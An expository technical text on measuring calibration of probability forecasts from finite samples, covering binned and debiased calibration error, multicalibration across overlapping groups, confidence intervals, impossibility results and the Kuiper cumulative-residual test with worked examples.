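# Measuring calibration from finite data, for one population and for many overlapping groups

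## Calibration, groups and what a finite sample can show

Many statistical models output a probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a patient has a particular disease. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 70% risk, about 70% have the disease. The idea goes back to early work on weather forecasting. It now matters wherever people act on a model's probabilities, including the confidence that language models give for their own answers.

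Anyone checking the model can see whether each patient has the disease, but not the patient's probability of having it, so they must estimate calibration from a limited number of outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated model will look slightly wrong on almost any real sample, and a badly calibrated one can look fine through luck or because its errors in one part of the population offset its errors in another.

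### Scores, residuals and calibration error

Write X for what the model knows about a case, f(X) for the probability it assigns, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The probability f(X) is the case's score. The residual is the outcome minus the score, Y − f(X), so a patient with score 0.7 has a residual of 0.3 if the disease is present and −0.7 if it is absent. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give the standard definition of a calibrated model:

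E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

E is the average over the whole population, and the vertical bar restricts that average to cases with a given score. Because Y is 0 or 1, its average is the proportion of cases in which the event happens. The condition means that the residuals average zero among the cases at each score.

Agreement on average is much weaker. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age. The models also had to state their confidence that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability, so the researchers could compare confidence with it directly, which is unusual. For OpenAI's o3, the average confidence was 54.1% and the average real probability was 54.2%. But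 o3's confidence tended to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, and these errors offset each other in the average. Across all the models, on the hardest questions (within one year), the average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%.

Calibration makes decisions simple. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by not having one on a wet day. That person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, no one who sees only the forecast can do better than to apply this rule to it. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

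Real models miss the condition by some amount, and the usual measure of that amount is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the gap between the score and the true outcome rate at that score. The ℓ1 form averages the absolute gap and the ℓ2 form averages its square:

ℓ1-ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |

ℓ2-ECE = E ( E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) )²

Suppose a model scores half its cases 0.2 and the other half 0.6, and the event happens in 20% of the first half and 80% of the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the ℓ1-ECE is 0.1 and the ℓ2-ECE is 0.02. A model with a gap of 0.1 at both scores has the same ℓ1-ECE but an ℓ2-ECE of 0.01, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Some writers, including Gopalan and Hu, take the square root of the ℓ2 form, so published values may not be directly comparable.

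Both forms describe the population, and computing them requires the true outcome rate at every score. A model with continuous output may never produce the same score twice, leaving at most one outcome to estimate each rate from. Binned ECE, the usual workaround, pools cases whose scores fall in the same interval.

### Groups, and errors that cancel

Calibration averages over everyone who shares a score, and those people may have little else in common. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 0.3, and 300 of them have the disease. The model looks calibrated at this score. But if half of the patients have diabetes, the disease rate could be 40% among the diabetics and 20% among the rest. The mean residual would then be +0.1 for the diabetics and −0.1 for the others. If the same pattern holds at every score, the ECE is zero for the population and 0.1 within each group.

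Groups of unequal size make the problem worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a rare condition and a disease rate of 48%, while the other 900 have a rate of 28%. The total is still 300 cases. The model now understates the small group's risk by 18 percentage points, but it overstates everyone else's by 2 points, so the errors cancel in the overall average.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give the extreme case. The outcome is always 1 in a group that makes up three quarters of the population and always 0 in the remaining quarter. A model that assigns 0.75 to everybody is perfectly calibrated, though it is wrong about every case. The two groups' errors cancel only because both groups have the same score. If the scores change by just 0.001, to 0.749 in the large group and 0.751 in the small one, the ℓ1-ECE jumps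 from 0 to 0.376.

The obvious remedy is to require calibration inside each group as well. Here a group is any part of the population that the features of a case define, such as "women over 60" or "patients with diabetes". Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the requirement under the name multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated for a stated collection of groups if, for every group S in the collection and every score v,

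E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S] = v

In practice, calibration need only hold within a small tolerance. How much it protects people depends on which groups are included. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated for that community, but the lender still turns down its creditworthy members. A short list of large groups therefore offers little protection. Calibration on every possible subset, however, would amount to predicting each person's true probability, which no small sample can support. As a compromise, they use reasonably large groups that a limited kind of rule can pick out, such as all combinations of four attributes.

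Fixing the values of four out of 20 yes-or-no features gives 77,520 possible groups, and each person belongs to 4,845 of them. When groups overlap, calibration on each one need not imply calibration overall, even if together they cover everyone. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) make this general point in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. Suppose three equally large blocks of people all have score 0.5, but their true rates are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If one group consists of the first two blocks and another of the last two, each group has a true rate of 0.5, so the model is multicalibrated for the pair. The true rate for the whole population, however, is 0.4. Including the whole population as one more group in the collection solves this problem.

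Multicalibration began as a fairness condition, and companies now use it to improve predictions generally. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs on hundreds of models at Meta. Users specify the features they care about, and the software corrects the scores across the groups those features can define.

### How much error chance produces

So far we have taken the true rates as given. With real data we have only a sample, so we need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

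If a calibrated model gives 100 cases a score of 0.5, each outcome is a fair coin toss, and each residual is +0.5 or −0.5, with variance 0.25. Averaging 100 independent residuals divides the variance by 100, to 0.0025, so the mean residual has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the event happens in 55 of the 100 cases, the mean residual is 0.05, which is one standard deviation from zero and unremarkable for a calibrated model.

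For n cases with arbitrary scores the same argument gives the null standard deviation,

σ = (1/n) √( Σ f(xᵢ)(1 − f(xᵢ)) )

which Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, compute separately for each group, using only the cases in it. Noise is greatest at scores near 0.5; 100 cases with score 0.1 have a σ of 0.03. It also shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of cases, so small groups are noisy even in a large data set.

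The null hypothesis is the hypothesis being tested, here that the model is calibrated. A test statistic is a number that measures how far the data depart from that hypothesis, such as the absolute mean residual. The null distribution is the distribution of the statistic when the null hypothesis is true. Calibration fixes the probability of every outcome once the scores are known, so we can simulate the null distribution on a computer by tossing a coin for each case, with the score as its probability of heads, computing the statistic, and repeating this thousands of times.

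The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. For 55 events in 100 it is 0.37. A test declares the model miscalibrated if the p-value is at or below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05. In this example, that happens when there are 39 or fewer events, or 61 or more. Declaring a calibrated model miscalibrated is a Type I error. Its probability here is 3.5%; it cannot be exactly 5% because the count is a whole number.

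Power is the probability that the test detects miscalibration when it exists. If the true rate is 0.6, the rule above detects it 46% of the time. If the true rate is 0.55, power is below 14%, and raising it to 80% would take about 780 cases. Power also depends on the statistic. Errors at high and low scores can offset each other, so a mean residual close to zero, like o3's, does not rule them out. Detecting them takes a statistic that measures parts of the score range separately, such as the Kuiper statistic, which is the largest absolute sum of residuals over any interval of scores.

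People often misread p-values. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the same errors among students, researchers and teachers of methodology. A common error is to read the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true. The 0.37 above does not mean that the model has a 37% chance of being calibrated. A large p-value also does not prove calibration, because 55 events in 100 are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate from about 0.45 to 0.65.

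*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the p-value also depends on every other assumption behind the calculation. For calibration, the main concern is independence. If the 100 cases were 20 patients, each recorded five times with the same outcome, σ would be 0.11, and a gap of 0.15 that appeared to be three standard deviations would be little more than one.

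### Evidence, size and location

It takes more than one number to determine whether there is evidence of miscalibration, how large it is and where it is, though people often expect one to be enough.

The strength of the evidence for a calibration error depends on the sample size as well as the size of the error. Tax and colleagues point out that the same measured error of 0.05 can be 20σ for one model and 2σ for another. If every score were 0.5, those figures would correspond to samples of 40,000 and 400 cases. The first error is certainly real, while the second could be chance. With a million cases, a gap of 0.002 is four standard deviations from zero, which is strong evidence of an error that hardly any user would care about. The size of an error is also hard to estimate because an absolute gap can never be negative, so chance makes it positive on average even when the true gap is zero.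 For the calibrated model with 100 cases at 0.5, the average absolute gap in a sample is 0.04.

A hospital study shows how hard it is to assess calibration by group at realistic sample sizes. Ryder, Badarny and colleagues (2026), in *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, fitted a single model of in-hospital death to Jewish and Arab stroke patients at one centre in northern Israel. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among the Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among the Arab patients, of whom 10 died. Predicted and observed deaths both total 41. The model may underpredict deaths in the first group and overpredict them in the second, with the errors cancelling in the total. But in both groups the confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths includes 1, so the data cannot rule out that the model is calibrated for both.

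Ryder and colleagues examined two groups named in advance, but locating an error usually means examining many more. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive-care patients, and audits it by age, sex, race and type of unit. Two groups had calibration gaps above 0.02 in size: +0.0243 among 895 Black or African American patients and −0.0303 among 1,826 patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown. The audit flagged both for recalibration, without adjusting for the number of groups examined. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) looks for regions of over- and underconfidence without defining them in advance.

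The more groups one examines, the more likely it is that at least one will look miscalibrated by chance. If 10,000 cases with score 0.5 are divided into 100 separate groups of 100, and the model is perfectly calibrated in every group, the test described above will still flag three or four groups on average. In 97 samples out of 100, the largest gap will exceed 0.1.

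## Why binned calibration error misleads on finite data

On a finite sample, binned ECE can be too high or too low. Chance variation in the outcomes raises it, while errors of opposite sign in the same bin cancel and lower it. Using fewer bins reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

The calculation has three steps. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K intervals, or bins, and sort the cases into them by score. In each bin, find the gap between the outcome rate and the mean score. Then average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

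binned ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) | ȳₖ − f̄ₖ |

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, ȳₖ is their outcome rate and f̄ₖ is their mean score. The gap, ȳₖ − f̄ₖ, is the bin's mean residual. Suppose 500 cases fall into three bins. The first has 200 cases with a mean score of 0.20 and 50 events, so its gap is 0.05. The second has 200 cases with a mean score of 0.50 and 90 events, so its gap is −0.05. The third has 100 cases with a mean score of 0.80 and 70 events, so its gap is −0.10. The binned ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

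*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice in machine learning. Image classifiers tend to be confident, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of cases, gave more accurate estimates in simulations.

### The upward bias

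Suppose a calibrated model gives every case in a bin a score near 0.5. With m cases, the bin's mean residual has a standard deviation of 0.5/√m. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is about 0.40/√m. Averaging over bins doesn't reduce this, because absolute gaps cannot cancel. With K equal bins, m is n/K, and so

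expected binned ECE ≈ 0.40 √(K/n)

For 1,000 cases the formula gives 0.04 with 10 bins of 100, and 0.13 with 100 bins of 10. The normal approximation is a little off for such small bins, and the exact value in the second case is 0.12. The true calibration error is zero in both. Exact values for other sizes are:

| Number of bins | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
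| 100 | 0.12 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Repeating the measurement on new data does not reveal the problem. With 1,000 cases and 100 bins, the binned ECE has a standard deviation of only 0.01 across samples, so a researcher would get values close to 0.12 every time and could easily mistake them for a real property of the model.

The bias also distorts comparisons between models because it is largest for calibrated ones. If the score is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.6, the mean residual of 100 cases is almost always positive, so taking its absolute value changes little. The expected gap is 0.101, while the true gap is 0.1. A calibrated model would therefore get about 0.04, and one with an error of 0.1 would get about 0.10. Noise also depends on the scores. In bins of 100, a calibrated model with scores near 0.95 has an expected binned ECE of 0.017, less than half that of a calibrated model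 with scores near 0.5.

Such distortions can lead to bad choices. Roelofs and colleagues took ten image classifiers and asked which of three methods of correcting the scores would leave the smallest calibration error. Binned ECE picked the best method for only three of the ten. (The researchers determined the best method from smooth curves that they had fitted to the data, since the true errors were unknown.)

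### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and the event always happens when the score is below 0.50 and never when it is above. A bin that covers the whole range has a mean score and an outcome rate of 0.50, so the gap between them is zero. But the true rate at each score is 0 or 1, so the ECE is about 0.5.

This is a simple case of Example 3.2 in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, by Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019). For any set of bins, and any model whose score rises or falls continuously from one end of the range to the other, they construct a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They put all the scores in a narrow range around 0.5. Within each bin, they make the event certain below a cutoff and impossible above it, and choose the cutoff so that the outcome rate equals the mean score.

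Even with unlimited data, binning can hide gaps but never raises the measured calibration error, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. For the same reason, splitting existing bins into smaller ones can only raise the population value or leave it unchanged.

In a milder example from Chatterjee and Barber, the true outcome rate alternates between c above and c below the score, completing m cycles over the score range. The ℓ2-ECE is c², but the binned version with K bins is at most c²K/m. If c is 0.2 and there are 25 cycles, the true value is 0.04, while the binned value with five bins is at most 0.008. Detecting most of the error requires more bins than cycles, and nobody knows the number of cycles in advance.

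Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration error of an image classifier on 25,000 ImageNet images. With 15 bins, the ℓ2 calibration error (after taking the square root) was about 0.02, and with more bins it was at least twice as high. They conclude that the usual 15 bins understate the error. But noise also rises with the number of bins. With 100 bins and 25,000 cases, it can add as much as 0.001 to the squared error, which on its own would look like a calibration error of 0.03. An increase in the estimate with more bins is therefore evidence of hidden miscalibration only if the estimate corrects for noise.

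### Subtracting the noise

Noise is easier to remove from squared gaps than from absolute ones. If m cases share the score s and the event has true rate y, the expected squared gap is

E (ȳ − s)² = (y − s)² + y(1 − y)/m

The last term is pure noise. It depends on the unknown rate y, but ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of it. The debiased estimator subtracts that amount in every bin:

debiased ℓ2-ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) [ (ȳₖ − sₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1) ]

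If the event occurs in 55 of 100 cases with score 0.5, the squared gap is 0.0025. Subtracting the correction, 0.55 × 0.45/99, which is also 0.0025, gives an estimate of zero. With exactly 50 events, the estimate is −0.0025. Replacing negative estimates with zero would make the average too high, bringing back some of the bias.

Meteorologists introduced this debiased estimator in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later proved that it needs much less data than the uncorrected one. To get within 50% of the true squared error, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of cases roughly proportional to B, the number of distinct scores the model can output, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to √B. Without the correction, the noise adds up over the B scores, but the errors that remain after it are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel. Going from 10 scores to 1,000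 multiplies the data requirement by about 100 without the correction and about 10 with it. The proof assumes independent cases and a model that outputs each of its B scores with probability at least 1/(2B).

For a model with continuous scores, the bin's mean score replaces sₖ. The result then estimates the binned error, so the correction removes noise but does not account for errors that cancel inside a bin.

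The ℓ1 form has no such simple formula. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new outcome rates around the observed ones, measuring how much this extra noise raises the binned ECE, and subtracting the rise. In their experiments the corrected estimate was closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, but they call the method a heuristic and prove nothing about it. For a calibrated model, it removes only 41% of the bias. The observed gaps already contain sampling noise, and the simulation adds an equal amount. This doubles the variance of the gaps, which raises their average absolute size by a factor of only √2. In the example with 10 bins of 100, the correction lowers the expected estimate from 0.040 to 0.023.

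### Choosing the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues let the data determine the number of bins. Their method tries two equal-mass bins, then three, then four, and so on, until some bin has a lower outcome rate than the bin below it. It then computes the binned ECE with the previous number of bins.

The rule assumes that the true outcome rate never falls as the score rises. Under this assumption, any reversal is due to noise and is a sign that the bins have become too small. The researchers argue that standard training methods should produce models that satisfy the assumption, at least with unlimited data. When the assumption is false, the rule can fail badly. In the example with scores between 0.49 and 0.51, two bins have outcome rates of 1 and 0, so the procedure immediately returns to a single bin and reports an error of about zero for a model whose error is 0.5.

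In simulations based on the ten image classifiers, the monotonicity rule's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins, although the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. The outcome rate rose with the score in every simulated model, so the simulations did not test what happens when that assumption fails. Even with the rule, a test needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 cases, it could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

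Formulas that set the number of bins, K, from the sample size, n, also have problems. In 2026, Chatterjee and Barber compared four choices of K (10, n^(1/3), √n and n/20) on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, using four pretrained models that predict whether a review is positive. Their reference value was itself an estimate, from a debiased binned estimator on 50,000 reviews. With n/20 bins the estimate stayed too high, as expected, because each bin has about 20 cases however large the sample is. For a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, the noise in the ℓ2 estimate is about K/(6n), which with n/20 bins is a permanent bias of about 0.008. Ten bins worked well for only two of the models. With √n bins the estimates gradually approached the reference value, while n^(1/3) still left a noticeable bias for two models. Their rank-based estimator, rankECE, came closest to the reference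 value overall.

### Confidence intervals

An estimate of calibration error is more useful with a confidence interval, but the standard ways of making one fail when the error is near zero. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) start from an estimator that multiplies the residuals of different cases in the same bin:

T = (1/n) Σₖ (1/(nₖ − 1)) Σ_{a≠b} Uₐ U_b

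U is a case's residual, and the inner sum covers all ordered pairs of different cases in bin k. The noise in two independent cases is unrelated, so the product of their residuals averages to the square of the bin's true mean residual, and no bias needs to be subtracted. If all the cases in a bin have the same score, T equals the debiased estimator above.

The difficulty is that the random error in T shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated models. If the model is miscalibrated, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If it is calibrated, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/(n√w), where w is the width of a bin. The same thing happens when you square a sample mean. If the true mean is 0.5, an error of 0.01 changes the square by about 0.01, but if the true mean is zero, the same error changes it by only 0.0001.

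Sun and colleagues therefore treat zero separately. Their interval for the ℓ2-ECE is the usual one, T plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, with an adjustment that keeps it from going below zero. It includes zero itself only if

T < z σ₀/(n√w)

where z is 1.645 for a 95% interval. For scores between 0 and 1, σ₀² is twice the integral of v²(1 − v)², which is 1/15. With 1,000 cases and 10 bins, the threshold is 0.0013. Taking the square root, an estimated error below about 0.037 is compatible with perfect calibration.

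The interval is valid for large samples under three assumptions. First, the gap between the true outcome rate and the score must change gradually with the score. Second, the scores must cover the whole range, every bin must gain cases as the sample grows, and no single bin can dominate. Third, if the gap changes at a bounded rate, the number of bins must grow faster than n^(1/4), because too few bins would hide errors, but more slowly than n, so that the bins aren't left almost empty.

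In simulations with only 100 cases, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The bootstrap did much worse for models with small errors. This common method repeatedly resamples the observed cases with replacement and uses the spread of the results as the interval. A bootstrap sample contains some cases more than once. When T pairs a case with its own copy, the product is a square and can't be negative, so the bias that T was designed to remove comes back.

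The choice of confidence interval can change the conclusion. One model that predicts Alzheimer's disease had an estimated calibration error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The interval of Sun and colleagues ran from 0 to 8.3%, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration, but also with a substantial error.

### Why no estimator works for every population

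All these repairs either estimate the binned error or assume something about how the outcome rate varies with the score. No cleverer estimator can avoid that choice. Chatterjee and Barber prove it by adapting a theorem from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose a model can output every score in some interval around c, and let Ê be any estimate of its ℓ2-ECE from n cases. Then

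sup_P | E[Ê] − ℓ2-ECE | ≥ c(1 − c)/2

The left side is the estimator's worst bias over all possible populations P. The right side does not depend on the sample size n, and for c = 0.5 it is 0.125.

The proof compares two populations that look the same in any sample of realistic size. In the first, scores vary continuously in a narrow range around c, and each outcome is 1 with probability equal to its score. The model is calibrated, so its ℓ2-ECE is zero. The second population is a fixed list of a huge number of cases, say a billion, drawn from the first together with their outcomes. Each score on the list belongs to only one case, so the true outcome rate at that score is 0 or 1. The average squared gap between score and outcome rate is about c(1 − c), which is 0.25 when c is 0.5.

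If we draw 1,000 cases from the list, the chance of drawing any case twice is at most 0.0005, and a sample without repeats is exactly like one from the first population. An estimator's average estimate, t, must therefore be almost the same for both populations. Its bias is t for the first and the difference between t and c(1 − c) for the second, so at least one of these is c(1 − c)/2 or more. When c is 0.5, the best compromise is to report 0.125 regardless of the data. A larger sample doesn't help, because the list could also be longer.

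Chatterjee and Barber show that, for any fixed model and population, their estimator approaches the true ℓ2-ECE as the sample grows. But no sample size guarantees that the estimate is close for every population, so a researcher cannot tell from the data alone whether the sample is large enough.

Suppose a method gives a valid 95% upper limit on the ℓ1-ECE for every population. The original theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that, if the scores are continuous, then in at least 95% of samples the limit must be no smaller than the average absolute residual. For a calibrated model with scores near 0.5, that average is about 0.5, so in at most 5% of samples could the method certify that the model is well calibrated.

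Showing that a model is badly calibrated is easier, because the true ECE is never smaller than the binned one. For n cases and K bins fixed in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the measured binned ECE exceeds its population value by at most √(K/n) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 cases, 10 bins and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.056. If the measured value is 0.10, the true ECE is therefore at least 0.044 with 95% confidence, without any assumptions about the shape of the errors. The same data give an upper limit of 0.124 on the population binned ECE, but no useful upper limit on the true ECE.

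Limiting the number of scores a model can give can avoid the problem. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest whole percent, it has 101 possible scores, and with enough data each will have many cases. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that any method that must produce a calibrated model for every population needs some form of binning. However, rounding changes the model, and the rounded model can be well calibrated even if the original is not.

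### What smoothness adds

The other way around this problem is to assume that cases with similar scores have similar outcome rates. Let the residual function r(v) be the true outcome rate at score v, minus v. In the billion-case list, where scores are near 0.5, r jumps between about +0.5 and −0.5 from one score to the next, so the outcome of one case gives no information about the outcome rate at neighbouring scores. If r cannot change that fast, neighbouring cases have nearly the same outcome rate, and it is legitimate to pool them.

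If r changes by at most L times the change in score, it varies by at most L/K within a bin of width 1/K. Binning lowers the ℓ2-ECE by the average variance of r within the bins, which is at most L²/(4K²). With L = 1 and 10 bins, this bound is 0.0025. The noise is about K/(6n) for a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, and the sum of the bound and the noise is smallest when K is about (3L²n)^(1/3). For 1,000 cases, this gives 14 bins if L is 1 and 42 if L is 5. The growth with n^(1/3) matches a rule that Chatterjee and Barber cite from earlier work, but the right number of bins also depends on L, which is unknown.

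Bounded variation is a weaker assumption. The total variation of r is the sum of its rises and falls over the score range, so bounding it allows a few sudden jumps but not endless oscillation. If the true outcome rate never falls as the score rises, the total variation is at most 2, because the rate and the score each contribute at most 1. The monotonicity assumption of Roelofs and colleagues therefore also rules out the billion-case list. Chatterjee and Barber prove that, for a total variation of V, the expected value of their estimator is within (V + 1)/n of the ℓ2-ECE. With V = 2 and 1,000 cases, the bias is at most 0.003. For the billion-case list, V is in the hundreds of millions, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

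Chatterjee and Barber consider bounded variation a mild assumption because standard classifiers usually learn smooth or monotone functions. But r depends on the population as well as the model, and the model in Kumar and colleagues' example is smooth. Groups can also make r change sharply. In the earlier example of a large group with score 0.749 and a small one with score 0.751, r drops from +0.251 to −0.751 over a score difference of 0.002. Bounded variation permits this single jump, but L would have to be about 500. A sample can't establish that r is smooth between the observed scores, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of the problem.

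A researcher unwilling to assume this can measure something other than ECE. Rossellini and colleagues propose the population counterpart of the Kuiper statistic, which can be estimated without any assumption about r because it doesn't require the outcome rate at any individual score.

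## The cumulative-difference statistic and its null distribution

The Kuiper statistic needs no bins. The residuals are added up in order of score, and the statistic is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest. Nicolaas Kuiper introduced it in the early 1960s to compare probability distributions. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, adapted it to probability forecasts and to groups. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, call it ECCE-R, where ECCE stands for "empirical cumulative calibration error" and R for range.

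### Building the statistic

Sort the n cases from the lowest score to the highest, and write fᵢ and yᵢ for the score and outcome of case i. Starting from C₀ = 0, add up the residuals one case at a time and divide by n:

Cₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ≤ₖ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The Kuiper statistic H is the highest of these values minus the lowest, counting the starting zero:

H = max(C₀, …, Cₙ) − min(C₀, …, Cₙ)

Here is the calculation for eight cases, with the division by n left to the end:

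| Score | Outcome | Residual | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The running total ranges from −0.3 to 2.0. The difference is 2.3, so H = 2.3/8 = 0.2875.

The residuals in any interval of scores add up to the running total at the end of the interval minus the running total just before it. The absolute value of this difference is at most the highest running total minus the lowest, so H is also the largest absolute sum of residuals over any interval of scores, divided by n. In the example, the largest sum is 2.3, from the six cases with scores from 0.3 to 0.9.

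The range must include the starting zero because the worst interval may begin with the first case. If all eight outcomes were 1, the running total would be 0.9 after the first case and 4.0 after the last. The worst interval would contain every case and sum to 4.0, but without the zero the range would be only 3.1. Tygert also points out that starting the running total at some other case would shift every value by the same amount and leave the range unchanged. The statistic is therefore equally sensitive to errors at low, middle and high scores.

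Tygert explains in *Kuiper's metric of calibration* that searching for the worst interval limits cancellation between positive and negative residuals. In the earlier model, scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and the event always happens when the score is below 0.50 and never when it is above. A single bin shows no error, but the running total climbs to about 0.25 halfway through and then falls back to zero, so H is about 0.25.

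A graph of Cₖ against k/n also shows where the errors are, because its slope between two points is the mean residual of the cases between them. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues drew this graph for an image classifier on 1.28 million ImageNet images. The classifier was well calibrated only for the third of the images with scores of at least 0.97, where the graph was flat.

Some data sets, such as surveys, give each case a weight wᵢ. The running total and its null standard deviation then become

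Cₖ = Σᵢ≤ₖ wᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

σ = √( Σ wᵢ² fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) ) / Σ wᵢ

With equal weights, σ is the null standard deviation given earlier, √(Σ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ))/n. Unequal weights add noise. Suppose 1,000 cases have scores near 0.5, ten with a weight of 100 and the rest with a weight of 1. Then σ is 0.080, about the same as for 39 equally weighted cases.

### A random walk without drift

If the model is calibrated, each residual has an expected value of zero. For example, a case with score 0.1 raises the running total by 0.9 with probability 0.1 and lowers it by 0.1 with probability 0.9. The running total is therefore a random walk without drift, meaning that it has no tendency to go up or down. The final value Cₙ is the mean residual, so its standard deviation is σ. If the model is miscalibrated over some range of scores, the walk drifts there. As the sample size n increases, the drift in the sum of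 residuals grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n, so the drift eventually exceeds the random variation.

Dividing the walk by σ gives its endpoint a variance of 1, whatever the scores are. With many cases, each step is tiny, and by the central limit theorem the sum over any long stretch is approximately normal. The path then behaves like Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and normal. The standardised Kuiper statistic, H/σ, has approximately the same distribution as the range (highest point minus lowest) of Brownian motion over one unit of time.

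The walk moves faster where scores are near 0.5 than where they are near 0 or 1. This affects when the walk reaches its extremes but not how far apart they are, so the limiting distribution is the same for every set of scores, and one table of p-values works for all models. Binned ECE has no such table because its null distribution depends on the scores and the bins.

### From the ratio to a p-value

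Feller (1951), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Range of Sums of Independent Random Variables*, worked out the distribution of this range. Tygert (2023), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, turns it into a series for the probability that the range is at most x:

F(x) = Σₖ [ 8/x² + 8/((2k − 1)²π²) ] exp( −(2k − 1)²π²/(2x²) )

The sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the p-value is 1 − F(H/σ). In the example with eight cases, Σ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) is 1.40, so σ = √1.40/8 = 0.148 and the ratio H/σ is 1.94. The first term of the series is 0.793 and the rest are negligible, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. The series converges so fast that eight terms are enough for full double precision even at x = 5.

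For large x there is a simpler formula. Feller's density can take the form 8 Σₖ (−1)^(k−1) k² φ(kx), where φ is the standard normal density. The first term dominates when x is large, and adding up its tail gives

p ≈ 8(1 − Φ(x))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = 2 this is too high by only 0.0005. It also avoids a numerical problem with the series, which for very large ratios subtracts a number almost equal to 1 from 1 and leaves only rounding error.

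| Distance from zero, in σ | p-value, Kuiper statistic | p-value, mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.046 |
| 2.5 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0027 |
| 4 | 0.00025 | 0.00006 |
| 5 | 0.0000023 | 0.0000006 |

The last column is for a two-sided test of the mean residual of all cases. A Kuiper ratio of 2 is unremarkable, although many readers are used to treating two standard deviations as significant. For a calibrated model, the ratio has an average of 2√(2/π), or about 1.6, and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The 5% threshold is 2.5.

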